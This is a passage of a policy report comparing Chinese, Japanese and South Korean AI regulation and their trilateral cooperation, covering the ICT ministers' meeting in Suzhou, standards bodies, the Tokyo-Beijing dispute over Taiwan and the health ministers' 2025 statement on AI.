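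"Controllable" can also refer to national control over technology. China's 2015 National Security Law calls for core information technology to be "secure and controllable" (安全可控), and its industrial policy often uses "independent and controllable" (自主可控) for chips and software that do not depend on foreign suppliers. Japan and South Korea, both US allies, could accept human control of AI in a joint text, but they would have reason to avoid the word "controllable" on its own, because Beijing could read it as support for technology free of American parts.

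### What each government counts as a harm

All three governments worry about misuse. Japan's Act mentions crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement. Deepfakes are the main concern behind South Korea's labelling rules. According to Cho, South Korean police recorded 3,411 cases of online sexual crime between November 2024 and October 2025, and 35.2 per cent involved deepfake material. The country's AI Basic Act addresses this harm only indirectly, because it regulates the companies that provide the tools, not the people who make most of the images. China's rules go further by also requiring users to declare AI-generated content when they post it.

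China has the most explicit rule on discrimination. Providers must prevent discrimination on grounds such as ethnicity, belief, sex, age, occupation and health at every stage, from choosing training data to providing the service. South Korea treats discrimination as a matter of fundamental rights, mainly in hiring, lending and public services. Japan's Act does not mention discrimination, but the country's guidelines cover it under fairness.

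Governments have so far made more plans than legal duties to address the loss of human control over AI. The 2025 version of China's framework added a principle of trustworthy use and "preventing loss of control" (防范失控). South Korea's presidential AI council approved seven task forces in November 2026, including one on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. That task force has until June 2027 to propose ten tasks, according to Segye Ilbo's *정부, AI 입법 기준 통일…초지능·사이버보안 등 7개 TF 가동*. The government does not intend to slow AI development in the meantime. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon said in September that South Korea was in no position to slow down, and spoke instead of taking responsibility for speed.

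The rules differ most in how they treat threats to the state. China's list of banned content begins with threats to state power and social stability. South Korea's AI Basic Act does not apply to defence and security, for which the government plans separate legislation. The Korean ministries' joint ethics principles, *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (2026), describe false information as a threat to democratic decision-making. They also list excessive dependence on AI, weaker human autonomy, changes in employment and the burden on natural resources. Officials in Seoul and Beijing could therefore agree that false content is dangerous but disagree about which content is false and whom it endangers.

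### One chatbot in three countries

Suppose a company in Tokyo has trained a general-purpose chatbot that writes text and makes images. It wants to offer the same product to the public in all three countries. Training took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, and the company expects two million daily users in South Korea.

A Japanese company can launch an AI model in Japan without filing anything under the AI Promotion Act. The company would be wise to follow the business guidelines, test the model and keep records, because corporate customers may ask for these and the government may seek the company's cooperation if something goes wrong.

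In South Korea, the Tokyo company counts as an AI business operator. Shin & Kim's *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026) cites OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, as a typical developer under the AI Basic Act. The company must check whether its chatbot is high-impact AI. An ordinary chat service is not, so the company can launch one after arranging notices and labels. If it has no office in South Korea, it must appoint a representative there if it averaged more than one million daily users in the last three months of the previous year. High revenue can also trigger this duty.

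If a South Korean bank later used the chatbot to decide on loans, that use would fall within a listed area. The ministry would probably treat the bank as a user and expect the supplier to meet the duties. But according to Park, the guidelines do not make clear whether the developer of a general-purpose model is responsible for uses beyond its control.

Launching in China would take the most work. The company would probably need a Chinese partner or subsidiary to hold the necessary licences. Before opening the service, it would have to document its training data, build a question bank, test the chatbot's answers and complete the filing. The Japanese version might well fail the tests, for example on questions about Taiwan or the Communist Party, so the company would have to retrain or filter it, creating a separate version for China.

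| | South Korea | Japan | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| File before launch | Nothing for this chatbot; the company checks for itself whether it is high-impact AI | Nothing under the AI Promotion Act | A security assessment and a filing with the CAC |
| Test | No legal duty at this size; risk assessment for the most powerful systems | Guidelines recommend it | Tests against 31 listed risks, with pass marks |
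| Label | Advance notice to users; a visible or hidden mark on files, always visible on deepfakes | No duty in the Act | A visible label and hidden data in the file |
| Report | The local representative's appointment; risk results only for the most powerful systems | Nothing routinely; the company must cooperate with government measures | Illegal content and illegal use; details of training data and algorithms when inspectors ask |
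| Who can penalise | The Ministry of Science and ICT, with orders and fines of up to 30 million won; grace period until at least January 2027 | Nobody under the Act; authorities can enforce other laws | The CAC, police and other regulators, with orders, suspension and fines |

The penalties also differ in scale. Under the amended Cybersecurity Law, Chinese authorities can fine a company up to 10 million yuan (roughly 1.4 million dollars) if it fails to stop banned content and the consequences are especially serious. They can also have foreign services blocked. For a large company, losing access to the Chinese market would cost far more than any South Korean fine.

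### Which duties overlap enough for joint work

The three countries' rules are closest on labelling. China requires AI-generated content to carry a visible label and hidden data that identifies it as AI-generated and names the service that produced it. South Korea accepts hidden marks for most files as long as people also get a notice. A single image file could therefore meet both countries' rules, and Japan's Act would not prevent a company from selling it there. The three governments could agree on a common format for the hidden data and on tools to read it without changing any law. Their standards agencies have had a memorandum on cooperation since 2010.

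A common labeling format would be useful because anyone can crop a visible mark out of a picture, as Park observes, and hidden marks help only if online platforms use shared specifications and tools to detect them. The format would need limits, though, because data that identify the user could help a government trace critics. Data that name only the AI service are fairly harmless.

Technical testing is a narrower area where the three governments' interests overlap. All three have an interest in knowing whether a chatbot gives instructions for a cyberattack, reveals personal data or treats job applicants differently by sex. Researchers could agree on how to ask test questions, how many times to repeat them and how to score the answers. Japan and South Korea each have an AI safety institute, a government-backed body that tests models and studies their risks, and the two institutes already work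 together.

The remaining duties have little in common. Japan and South Korea have no equivalent to China's filing requirement for public chatbots, and neither could adopt a test for core socialist values. South Korea's high-impact category has no counterpart in Japan's Act. Japan would need new legislation to join a shared system of penalties, because it has no fines to coordinate.

Those who doubt that common rules are possible can cite differences between the countries' existing rules as well as political mistrust. Agreeing on the word "safe" would not settle what a company has to do, because one government asks whether a system could hurt someone and another also asks whether its answers threaten the state. South Korea is still revising its guidelines and has suspended fines, so its negotiators would have trouble saying what the country's own standard will be in a year.

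Governments can use the same test even if their laws differ. A test measures how often a model does something, and each government can then decide what rate is acceptable and whether to act. South Korea's ministry has already drawn on American risk guidance and the EU's AI Act for its high-impact guidelines, and it plans to adapt its form for assessing effects on rights once the EU publishes its own. Under Article 34 of the AI Basic Act, a company that has taken equivalent measures counts as having met its high-impact duties, which could allow South Korea to recognise work done under another standard. Article 13 of Japan's AI law similarly ties guidelines to international norms.

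Companies would welcome such an approach. Frederico Costa of Amazon Web Services told a conference in South Korea that the greatest cost often comes from differences between national rules rather than from any one country's rules (Shim, 2026, *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*). He recommended common international standards so that a company could reuse its compliance work in other countries. Amazon would gain from this because it sells AI services across borders, but so would the Tokyo company with its chatbot.

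Some tests are safer to share than others. Governments can publish a method for reading labels or measuring discrimination with little risk. Sharing a test of whether a model can break into a power grid is riskier, because the questions and results could help an attacker. Japan and South Korea, both allies of the United States, would hesitate to show such results to China, and China would hesitate to show them its own. Joint testing among the three would most likely have to begin with less dangerous subjects.

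## The ICT ministers' meeting in Suzhou, April 2025

The three-way ICT ministers' meeting resumed in Suzhou, in eastern China, on 11 April 2025, nearly seven years after the previous one. It is the only such meeting known to have followed the leaders' promise of May 2024. The delegations described their policies, signed joint minutes and agreed to stay in touch, but no published account lists AI among the subjects they discussed. An eighth meeting was due in South Korea in 2026, but by early December there was no known report that it had taken place. The three countries' standards bodies, where engineers and companies agree on technical specifications, have covered AI in more detail than the ministries.

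### Who came and what they discussed

Vice ministers led all three delegations. The Trilateral Cooperation Secretariat's *7th China-Japan-Korea ICT Ministers’ Meeting Held in Suzhou, China* (2025) names them as Zhang Yunming of China's MIIT, Kang Do-hyun of South Korea's MSIT and Takuo Imagawa of Japan's MIC. The three ministers had attended the 2018 meeting in Tokyo. The vice ministers signed minutes in Suzhou, but a vice minister is less able than a minister to commit a government to something new. Full ministers did take part when China and South Korea revived their own ICT dialogue in August 2026, according to Global Times' *China, South Korea resume ICT dialogue after 8 years* (2026).

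Officials in Seoul had been planning the Suzhou meeting since well before the 2024 summit. In March 2023, South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT (2023) issued a notice asking researchers to suggest topics for cooperation with China and Japan, which listed the seventh ICT ministers' meeting as planned. The meeting took place 25 months later. The Asia Business Daily's *Korea-Japan-China Share Joint Recognition on Contributing to Sustainable Development in Northeast Asia* nevertheless describes it as a result of the summit. Both accounts can be true if the ministry already had a plan and the summit gave it the political clearance to go ahead.

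The agenda had three items: ICT policies and industrial practice, next-generation ICT, and digital innovation and its applications. It closely resembled the agenda of 2018, when the ministers discussed new ICT and its uses. The Trilateral Cooperation Secretariat says the delegations also discussed how to follow up the Seoul summit, but gives no details.

The Secretariat lists the joint minutes by title among its documents, but no copy of the text has been found, so the readouts are the only source on their contents. The readouts mention support for the Secretariat as a "hub for cooperation", an acknowledgement of the industry event held the same day, and the plan for a next meeting. It is not known whether the minutes themselves refer to AI.

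Even so, the Suzhou meeting has fewer known results than the ministers' 2006 meeting in Xiamen. According to the Trilateral Cooperation Secretariat, the ministers agreed in Xiamen on six priority programmes, including one to train ICT specialists from Southeast Asia and pay the costs of trainees from the poorer countries. The accounts of Suzhou contain no comparable list, and the Secretariat's only entry under "Outcome" is the industry event.

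### The industry event

The Secretariat organised this event with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under MIIT. Nine speakers from companies, universities and research institutes gave talks on new digital technologies, inclusion and green development, according to the Trilateral Cooperation Secretariat's *Trilateral Innovation Dialogue and ICT Industry Matchmaking Event* (2025).

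Lee Hee-sup, then the Secretariat's secretary-general, opened it by describing a "historic civilizational shift" set off by AI. He warned that economic and security interests were becoming harder to separate, which left less room for cooperation on technology. He proposed that the three countries compete for technological superiority in some areas and work together in others, such as climate change, disasters, disease and poverty. The Secretariat's report of his speech does not include the risks of AI among these shared problems. Lee had drawn the same distinction at the ministers' meeting earlier that day, but the account of that speech does not mention AI.

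Zhang made three proposals to the companies: a joint hub for advanced innovation, closer integration of the three countries' digital industries, and more resilient supply chains. The proposals treat technology as a matter of industrial cooperation, as Wang Yi did in Busan in 2023 and Li Qiang did in Seoul in 2024. The Secretariat does not report any Japanese or South Korean reply.

### How the accounts compare

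Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published its account of the meeting as *Results of Seventh Meeting of Japanese, Chinese, and Korean Information and Communications* (2025). The Asia Business Daily reported an announcement by South Korea's ministry. No readout from MIIT has been found, although China hosted the meeting.

| Account | Subjects mentioned | AI | AI safety | Next meeting |
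| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications | National policies, next-generation ICT, digital applications, technology for older people | No | No | South Korea, 2026 |
| South Korea's ministry, through the Asia Business Daily | National policies, next-generation ICT, digital applications | No | No | South Korea, in connection with the tenth summit |
| Trilateral Cooperation Secretariat | The same, plus industrial achievements and follow-up to the 2024 summit | Only in its separate report on the industry event | No | South Korea, no date |
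| China's MIIT | No readout known; the Secretariat summarises Zhang's speech to companies | Not in that summary | No | Not known |

The Japanese readout is the most cautious about joint work. It presents the meeting mainly as an exchange of information about what each government is already doing. In it, the participants recognise that "initiatives in each country" will help the region's ICT sector develop and give momentum to cooperation, whereas in the South Korean readout the three countries agree that cooperation itself will contribute to sustainable development.

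Only the Japanese readout mentions technology for older people. All three countries have ageing populations, and the ministers had named ageing as a common challenge in 2018. This is also the closest any account comes to paragraph 32 of the leaders' declaration, which concerned the effects of AI on everyday life. But the readout discusses adapting digital technology to older people's needs and does not mention protecting them from harm.

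The delegations very probably discussed AI, since it would have been hard to spend a day on next-generation ICT in April 2025 without doing so. Judging by the readouts, though, they reached no agreement on AI that any of them thought worth announcing. In 2018, the ministers had at least welcomed an exchange among companies on AI and connected devices.

The choice of ministries may explain part of this. MSIT administers South Korea's AI Basic Act, and MIC is one of the two ministries behind Japan's AI Guidelines for Business. In China, however, the internet regulator CAC decides whether a chatbot may launch publicly, and the Secretariat lists only MIIT as the Chinese participant. A serious discussion of how to test chatbots would have needed CAC, which is not part of this channel.

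### The eighth meeting

Japan and South Korea described the next meeting differently on the day they agreed to it. According to the Japanese readout, the participants "decided" to meet in South Korea in 2026. The South Korean announcement tied the meeting to the tenth Trilateral Summit, on dates that the three countries would agree on. If the summit is delayed beyond 2026, the ministers could therefore miss the date in the Japanese readout while still following the South Korean plan.

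The dispute between Tokyo and Beijing that began in November 2025 has kept the leaders from meeting. Japan is due to host the leaders and South Korea the ICT ministers, so the two meetings are presumably linked by timing.

There is no known report of an eighth ICT ministers' meeting in English- or Korean-language news up to early December 2026, and in April 2026 the Trilateral Cooperation Secretariat listed no document from one. An eighth meeting would probably have been reported, since Japan, South Korea and the Secretariat all publicised the Suzhou meeting on the day it happened. But a small meeting could have gone unnoticed, and one could still take place before the end of the year.

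The ministries still held bilateral talks in 2026, the year South Korea was supposed to host China and Japan together. Imagawa travelled to Seoul in February for a forum with a South Korean vice minister, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the Second Japan-Korea ICT Policy Forum* (2026). South Korea and China held their dialogue in August.

The follow-up to Suzhou was weak because no one was responsible for it. The 2011 arrangement had assigned this to a committee of directors-general, but in 2018 the ministers agreed that the arrangement needed revising. According to the Japanese readout, the delegations in Suzhou agreed to continue exchanges "at the working level" in light of changes in each country and progress in cooperation. The published accounts do not mention the revision, name a committee or set a date for officials to meet. The Secretariat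 can help with a meeting but cannot call one. Once the summit was delayed, the next ICT meeting had no fixed date and no group of officials assigned to set one.

The Suzhou meeting also fulfilled only half of the leaders' promise in paragraph 31, which covered the science and technology ministers as well. None of the accounts mentions the science meeting. Reviving it would have been a separate task, since China and Japan run it through other ministries, and the ICT meeting doesn't show whether the science ministers have met since December 2019.

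### Open-source software and patents

The three countries can do some technical work together without their ministers meeting. Their forum on open-source software, whose code anyone may use and change, produced practical but modest results. In Jeju in 2016, participants' plans included technical help for a tourist information platform run by the Chinese city of Luoyang. In Tianjin a year later, they agreed to expand shared test systems for "trustworthy" services that connect different providers' clouds. "Trustworthy" here refers to dependable computing, not to AI.

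The Trilateral Cooperation Secretariat lists no outcomes on AI for the forums of 2015 to 2019. Its list ends with the 18th forum, in Seoul in November 2019, where the participants dealt with training, certification and the wider use of open-source software. The list may be out of date, so the forum may have continued since then.

In 2024 the leaders gave the three patent offices a firmer task, which was to improve how they handle inventions in fields such as AI. The offices can work on this without the ICT ministers, but the instruction will have no result until the offices change how they examine applications.

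### The standards bodies

The most detailed three-way discussions of AI take place among four telecommunications standards bodies: the China Communications Standards Association (CCSA), South Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), and Japan's Association of Radio Industries and Businesses (ARIB) and Telecommunication Technology Committee (TTC). Their standards specify technical details such as how a phone connects to a network, and companies usually follow them so that their products work together. Governments support this work, but the bodies can meet without a summit.

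They held their 18th joint meeting in Dunhuang, in western China, on 9 and 10 July 2024, six weeks after the leaders met in Seoul. The 32 participants included officials from MIIT. Experts discussed how AI could be used in telecommunications and what standards it would need. According to SESEC, a European project that follows standards work in China, all parties stressed the "safe and credible governance of AI". "Credible" is probably a translation of 可信 (*kexin*), which also means "trustworthy". If so, engineers from the three countries used much the same language as their leaders, but they also discussed how industry could put it into practice, which the leaders had not done.

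SESEC's account warrants some caution because the only speeches it summarises are by Chinese participants. It also reports agreement that the subject is important, but names no standard that the bodies wrote together.

The 19th standardization meeting took place in Seoul from 4 to 6 November 2025. ARIB's *日中韓情報通信標準化会議 第 19 回(CJK-19)の概要* (2025) reports 36 participants, half of them from the host, TTA. AI was one of the main themes, along with 6G (the next generation of mobile networks), virtual worlds and quantum technology.

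Each body mostly presented its own country's work. CCSA's speaker described eight Chinese working groups on AI, covering subjects including data, models, platforms and security, as well as research on AI agents and robots. TTA's speakers presented a South Korean scheme that certifies AI systems as trustworthy, and a plan for "physical AI", which acts in the material world. ARIB's speaker covered the use of AI in Japan's 6G projects. A guest from the European standards body ETSI explained its work on trustworthy AI and how this work fits the EU's AI Act. The participants agreed to continue the discussion, but the summary does not mention a joint standard for trustworthy AI, a common format for labelling AI-generated content or a shared test for chatbots.

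The three countries work together in smaller groups. The information security group reported in Seoul on standards for AI security and blockchain, and on joint papers for Study Group 17, which writes international security standards at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. Joint papers are a concrete output because each presents a single text from three countries to a body that works largely by consensus. ARIB does not give the papers' titles, so they may deal with blockchain or other subjects instead of AI.

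These groups continue only as long as their members use them. In Seoul the four bodies abolished a group on network architecture that had been inactive for several years. They also turned down a South Korean proposal for a full working group on media compression, because CCSA considered the subject outside its remit and ARIB had no members who wanted to join. TTA got a temporary group instead. A joint group on AI testing would likewise require each body to find experts willing to do the work.

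The mobile communications group is the busiest. In January 2025 it met in Fuzhou, in south-eastern China, with 73 participants, and others could join online. According to ARIB, one of the group's purposes is to draft joint papers for the ITU group that sets the requirements for each generation of mobile networks.

It held its 75th meeting in Busan on 7 and 8 January 2026, two months into the dispute between Tokyo and Beijing. The participants tried to settle their remaining differences on 6G performance before an ITU meeting in Geneva in February that was due to set the requirements. They also discussed AI-RAN, the use of AI in a mobile network's base stations. TTA proposed working together to spread the technology to developing countries in the Asia-Pacific region, according to ZDNet Korea's *TTA, 한중일 AI 네트워크 표준화 논의*. The next steps were to open a discussion on AI-RAN standards at a regional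 meeting in Brunei in April and to work out a three-way plan.

This is the most specific three-way cooperation on AI in any of these channels, and it continued when the leaders were not meeting. Its subject is narrow, though. AI-RAN is meant to improve networks, and a standard for it would not cover how to keep a chatbot from giving dangerous advice. The account comes from TTA, which was promoting South Korea's own network strategy, so the Chinese and Japanese bodies may have been less committed to the plan than it suggests.

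On broader AI standards, South Korea's TTA and Japan's TTC have also signed a letter of intent with Europe's ETSI to explore a worldwide partnership for AI specifications, according to Telecompaper's *ETSI to explore 3GPP-inspired AI standards partnership with Japanese, South Korean peers*. Their model is 3GPP, the partnership that writes the specifications for mobile networks. ETSI's guest at the Seoul meeting had invited cooperation with all three countries, but Telecompaper names no Chinese body in the new project. A Chinese body could still join, since the letter covers only preliminary work and China's CCSA already belongs to 3GPP.

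## The dispute between Tokyo and Beijing, and the health ministers' agreement on AI

On 7 November 2025, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a conflict over Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival. China demanded that she withdraw the remark, postponed a meeting of culture ministers and refused to set a date for the tenth Trilateral Summit. The three countries' health ministries still met in Seoul on 14 December 2025 and agreed on a joint statement with more practical detail on AI than the leaders' 2024 declaration.

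### The remark and China's response

Relations had looked calm a week earlier. Takaichi and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met for about 40 minutes in Gyeongju, South Korea, on 31 October. Xi promised to work towards a "constructive and stable" relationship, according to KBS World's *Xi, Takaichi Hold 1st China-Japan Summit, Vow to Build 'Constructive, Stable' Ties*.

In her remark to the lower house's Budget Committee, Takaichi said a Taiwan contingency "could constitute" a survival-threatening situation for Japan. This is a legal term for a situation in which Japan may exercise collective self-defence, meaning it may use force to help another country under attack. She was therefore raising the possibility that Japan would fight over Taiwan even if nobody had attacked Japan itself.

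It is debatable how new the remark was. The Jiji Press report *1 Year On, Hopes Fading for Early Japan-China Summit* (2026) says it apparently went beyond the line of earlier prime ministers. The Straits Times' *China's Xi shakes hands with Takaichi as ties remain strained* reports that officials in Tokyo had long held this view, but earlier prime ministers had avoided stating it in public. The two accounts are compatible if what was new was a prime minister saying it publicly.

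TRT World reported in *China, Japan and South Korea to hold health meeting* that China had warned its citizens against travelling to Japan and halted imports of Japanese seafood. By November 2026 China had also restricted exports of rare earths and other critical minerals, which manufacturers use in cars, computer chips and jet engines.

The dispute affected three-way cooperation within two weeks. The culture ministers were due to meet in Macau on 24 November, but Beijing asked on 18 November to postpone the meeting, a source in South Korea's culture ministry told The Japan Times (2025). On 24 November, a reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning about reports that China had rejected a Japanese proposal to hold the leaders' meeting in January 2026. Mao said that conditions were "not yet ready" for that meeting, according to CGTN's *MFA* (2025).

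South Korea's presidential election and the resignation of Takaichi's predecessor, Shigeru Ishiba, had already delayed the summit, according to a Jiji Press report carried in Adnkronos' *China Refuses to Hold 3-Way Summit with Japan* (2025). The dispute therefore explains why the summit has not taken place since November 2025, but not why the leaders held none in the 18 months before that.

### How each government describes the dispute

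China, which regards Taiwan as part of its territory, blames Japan for the damage to three-way cooperation. Mao said Takaichi's "blatant and erroneous" remarks about Taiwan had undermined its "foundation and atmosphere", according to Xinhua's *Conditions not yet ready for holding China-Japan-ROK summit meeting* (2025). She had given much the same reason for postponing the culture ministers' meeting. She said Japan should retract the remarks and show its sincerity "with concrete actions". Mao also objected to the legal argument, saying that the UN Charter's right of collective self-defence exists to protect the collective security of the international community (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on November 19, 2025*).

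China had added conditions by September 2026. That month Foreign Minister Wang Yi met Takeshi Iwaya, a former Japanese foreign minister, and told him that Japan urgently needed to correct its leader's words and actions on Taiwan. Wang also asked for a correct attitude to history and an "objective and rational" view of China, 이 (2026) reports in *APEC 中日회담 무산…"日, APEC서 시진핑 못 만나는 유일한 국가"*. These added requests are vaguer than a retraction, so Beijing could decide that Tokyo had not met them even if Takaichi took back her words.

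Japan says its policy has not changed. On 25 November 2025 the cabinet adopted a statement that Takaichi's remarks were consistent with Japan's existing position, that the government would judge any situation on all the information available, and that it saw no need for a review. This summary of the statement comes from a question by a reporter for People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, recorded in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on November 26, 2025*.

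A year later, Takaichi again said there had been "no change whatsoever" from the position Japan took in its 1972 joint communiqué with China. Khaleej Times notes in *Did China give Japan's Prime Minister Takaichi a frosty reception at APEC?* (2026) that Japan declared in the communiqué that it "fully understands and respects" Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China.

These positions leave little room for compromise wording. Beijing wants Takaichi to withdraw a particular sentence, while Tokyo maintains that it changed nothing. Withdrawing it could also suggest that a war over Taiwan would never meet Japan's legal test, which would constrain later governments.

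The two governments also disagree about whether they need to settle the dispute before they meet. China has made talks conditional on a Japanese concession. Japan wants talks because of the dispute. Takaichi said communication matters "precisely because there are pending issues", according to the Jiji Press report *Japan's Takaichi Ends APEC Summit without Talks with China's Xi*. Her chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, had criticised the postponement of the culture meeting on similar grounds, saying China's stance threatened to set back "cultural and other people-to-people exchanges", according to Adnkronos' *Japan Criticizes China's Decision to Put Off Trilateral Meeting* (2025).

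South Korea has not taken a side on three-way cooperation. In September 2026 its foreign minister, Cho Hyun, told the Trilateral Cooperation Secretariat's new leaders that Seoul would help the three countries find common ground and asked them to provide a platform for communication, The Korea Herald reported. *The region has no table, Korea must rekindle the trilateral* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times that month, also treats the Secretariat as the best place to start. But the Secretariat's Chinese and Japanese officials answer to the two governments in dispute.

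### The leaders' missed opportunities in November 2026

The leaders had two chances to talk in the same week. On 17 November Takaichi attended the ASEAN Plus Three summit in Manila. Li Qiang, the Chinese premier, had been in the city but flew home the day before, and the agriculture minister, Zhang Zhu, attended in his place. *(Update) Japan, China Leaders Do Not Meet at ASEAN Plus 3 Summit* (2026), also from Jiji Press, mentions speculation that Li wanted to avoid appearing beside Takaichi. Li would also represent China at a Trilateral Summit.

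China still took part in the forum. Zhang shook hands with Takaichi, and the participating governments issued a joint statement on energy security, food security and maritime trade.

Xi hosted the APEC summit, which opened in Shenzhen the next day. He shook hands with Takaichi on both days but held no formal talks with her. A Japanese foreign ministry spokesman called the first handshake "normal protocol". According to 이, a Chinese source had told the Japanese news agency Kyodo before the summit that Xi would hold talks with the leaders of all the major participants except Japan.

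South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, met Takaichi in Manila and Xi in Shenzhen, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lee, Takaichi stress security ties as concerns mount over a 'Second Yalta'* and Defence24's *East Asian diplomacy on the sidelines of APEC* report. The Chinese and Japanese leaders were the only pair not talking, which was enough to rule out a Trilateral Summit.

### What the health ministries agreed on AI

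The health meeting in Seoul was the 18th in a series that began in 2007, after the three countries had worked together to prepare for pandemic influenza. South Korea's health minister, Jeong Eun-kyeong, hosted it, and Japan's health minister, Kenichiro Ueno, attended in person. China sent Feng Yong, director-general for international cooperation at its National Health Commission, according to The Korea Times' *Korea, China, Japan agree on health care cooperation amid Tokyo-Beijing squabble*.

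Feng ranked well below the other two. When South Korea hosted the series in December 2019, the head of the Commission, Ma Xiaowei, attended, according to the Trilateral Cooperation Secretariat's *12th Tripartite Health Ministers' Meeting in Seoul, ROK* (2019). The dispute may explain the difference, but ministers had missed the meeting before, in Beijing in 2023, when vice ministers signed for all three countries, according to the National Health Commission's *China, ROK Japan sign health memum* (2023).

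*Joint Statement of The 18th Tripartite Health Ministers' Meeting* (2025), published by Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, covers AI under three headings.

The longest passage concerns universal health coverage, the goal of giving everyone access to the care they need. The ministries call AI and digital technologies "transformative enablers" of this goal as populations age, chronic disease increases and health workers remain too few. They say they "will expand" fair access to services, giving priority to rural and poorly served areas, through telemedicine (remote consultations), health services on mobile phones and AI systems that support diagnosis. For example, a clinic without a specialist might use AI to flag suspicious X-rays and then consult a hospital doctor by video.

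The ministries "intend to harness" AI to make care for older people more efficient and improve its quality. They do not specify any uses, which could include sensors that detect falls or software that schedules home carers' visits.

The passage on mental health is more specific. To strengthen suicide prevention, the ministries "will also promote the responsible use" of online counselling, mobile applications and AI-based tools for risk prediction and diagnosis. The statement as a whole calls for finding people at high risk early and intervening in time. A risk-prediction tool would typically use patterns in medical records, questionnaires or messages to estimate who may be in danger.

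These verbs are firmer than "strive to" and "note", which the leaders used in 2024. Unlike the leaders, the ministries also say what AI is for and who should benefit first.

It would be hard to check whether the ministries have kept their promises, because they set no number of clinics, budget or date for expanding access. Each country could also carry out most of the agreement alone. The clearest joint task is to "share experiences" of using digital technologies within each country's own infrastructure and rules, and to share policies and innovative practices in mental health. The ministries promised only to use these tools, although The Korea Times reported that the three countries would "maximize" their use.

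### What the statement leaves out

The ministries do not mention validation, which means testing whether a medical system works on the patients who will depend on it. An AI system that reads scans well in a large Seoul hospital may do worse on older machines or different patients in a mountain village. Since the ministries want to reach rural areas first, they would use AI where local specialists are least able to catch its mistakes. They come closest to addressing this problem when they refer to "context-appropriate application".

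Validation matters even more in suicide prevention, because suicide attempts are rare and even an accurate tool produces many false alarms. Suppose that 100 people in a population of 100,000 will attempt suicide within a year, and that a tool identifies 80 of them but also flags 5 per cent of everyone else. It will miss 20 people and wrongly flag 4,995, so fewer than one in 60 of those it flags will attempt suicide that year. Such a tool could still be useful if the response is a friendly call from a nurse, but it could do serious harm if the response is to tell an employer or put someone in hospital against their will. The ministries do not define "responsible" or say which responses they consider acceptable.

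The ministries also neither propose sharing patient records nor rule it out. Researchers could test a system more thoroughly with records from all three countries, but those records are among the most private information that a government or hospital holds. The ministries do not mention safer alternatives either, such as sending a test to each country and sharing only the scores.

The text also does not deal with liability. If software misses a tumour, a patient may have a claim against the doctor, the hospital or the developer, depending on the country. In South Korea, the "user" whom the developer has to protect would probably be the hospital rather than the patient. A patient in Japan would have to rely on laws other than the AI Promotion Act. The health ministries left these differences in place by referring to their "respective" regulatory frameworks.

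The ministers could hardly have settled such questions in a short statement, but they could have given them to officials, as they have done for pandemics. In 2024 they adopted a memorandum on pandemics that provides for information sharing, joint research and exchanges of experts, and renewed an accompanying joint action plan. No similar arrangement exists for AI, so no official is responsible for organising even the exchange of experience.

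### The other ministers' meetings

China and Japan also kept meeting in a few other fields. The table covers five of about twenty series of three-way ministers' meetings, those on culture, health, finance, ICT and the environment.

| Date | Meeting | Host or chair | Status in early December 2026 | AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 November 2025 | Culture ministers, Macau | China | Postponed at Beijing's request | No discussion, since the meeting did not take place |
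| 14 December 2025 | 18th health ministers' meeting, Seoul | South Korea | Held; joint statement | Yes: access to care, ageing and suicide prevention |
| 3 May 2026 | 26th meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors, Samarkand, Uzbekistan | South Korea | Held; joint message | Only as a source of demand for exports |
| 2026, no date known | 8th ICT ministers' meeting | South Korea | Due; no known report that it took place | Not known |
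| 2026, no date known | 19th health ministers' meeting | China | Due; no known report of a date or of a meeting | Not known |
| 19–20 December 2026 | 27th environment ministers' meeting, Yokohama | Japan | Scheduled | Agenda not published |

Finance officials also kept working together while China and Japan were in open dispute, pursuing a technical task from May to November 2026. In the *Joint Message of the 26th Trilateral Finance Ministers' and Central Bank Governors' Meeting*, published by Japan's Ministry of Finance (2026), the three countries credit "robust AI-related global demand" with lifting their exports of semiconductors and the machines that make them. The participants made no decision on AI at the May meeting, but they gave their deputies until the end of 2026 to agree on how to continue talks about linking payment systems and regulating stablecoins, digital tokens that usually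 track the value of a currency. On 26 November the three countries and the Southeast Asian governments agreed to look for ways to connect payments and align their rules on digital assets, according to AsiaOne's *China, Japan, South Korea and ASEAN launch talks on digital payments* (2026).

On 16 and 17 November 2026, China hosted two online policy dialogues for environment officials from the three countries. One was the 13th on air pollution and the other was the first on noise, light pollution and bad smells, as 日本時事新聞 reports in *日中韓の環境相会合、12月20日に横浜で 日中の会談も予定、3年ぶり日本開催* (2026). Li left Manila on 16 November, the day the dialogues began. The officials discussed monitoring with digital technology, though the newspaper's account does not mention AI.

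The environment ministers planned to sign a joint communiqué in Yokohama on 20 December, and the Japanese and Chinese ministers were due to hold bilateral talks the same day. Japan's environment ministry did not say which ministers would attend when it announced the meeting on 24 November. If a Chinese minister attends, he or she will be visiting Japan for a three-way meeting while the leaders' summit, which Japan is also due to host, remains blocked.

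### Why the health meeting went ahead

The health ministers met even though Beijing had postponed the culture ministers' meeting, perhaps because health talks did not conflict with the pressure China was applying to Japan. China was discouraging its citizens from visiting Japan, and a culture meeting meant to promote exchanges between the two peoples would have contradicted that policy. Officials could discuss telemedicine in Seoul without undermining it. Disease and ageing are also less sensitive than security, and no government wants to appear to put a quarrel ahead of patients, but this may have mattered less, since culture is hardly more sensitive than health.

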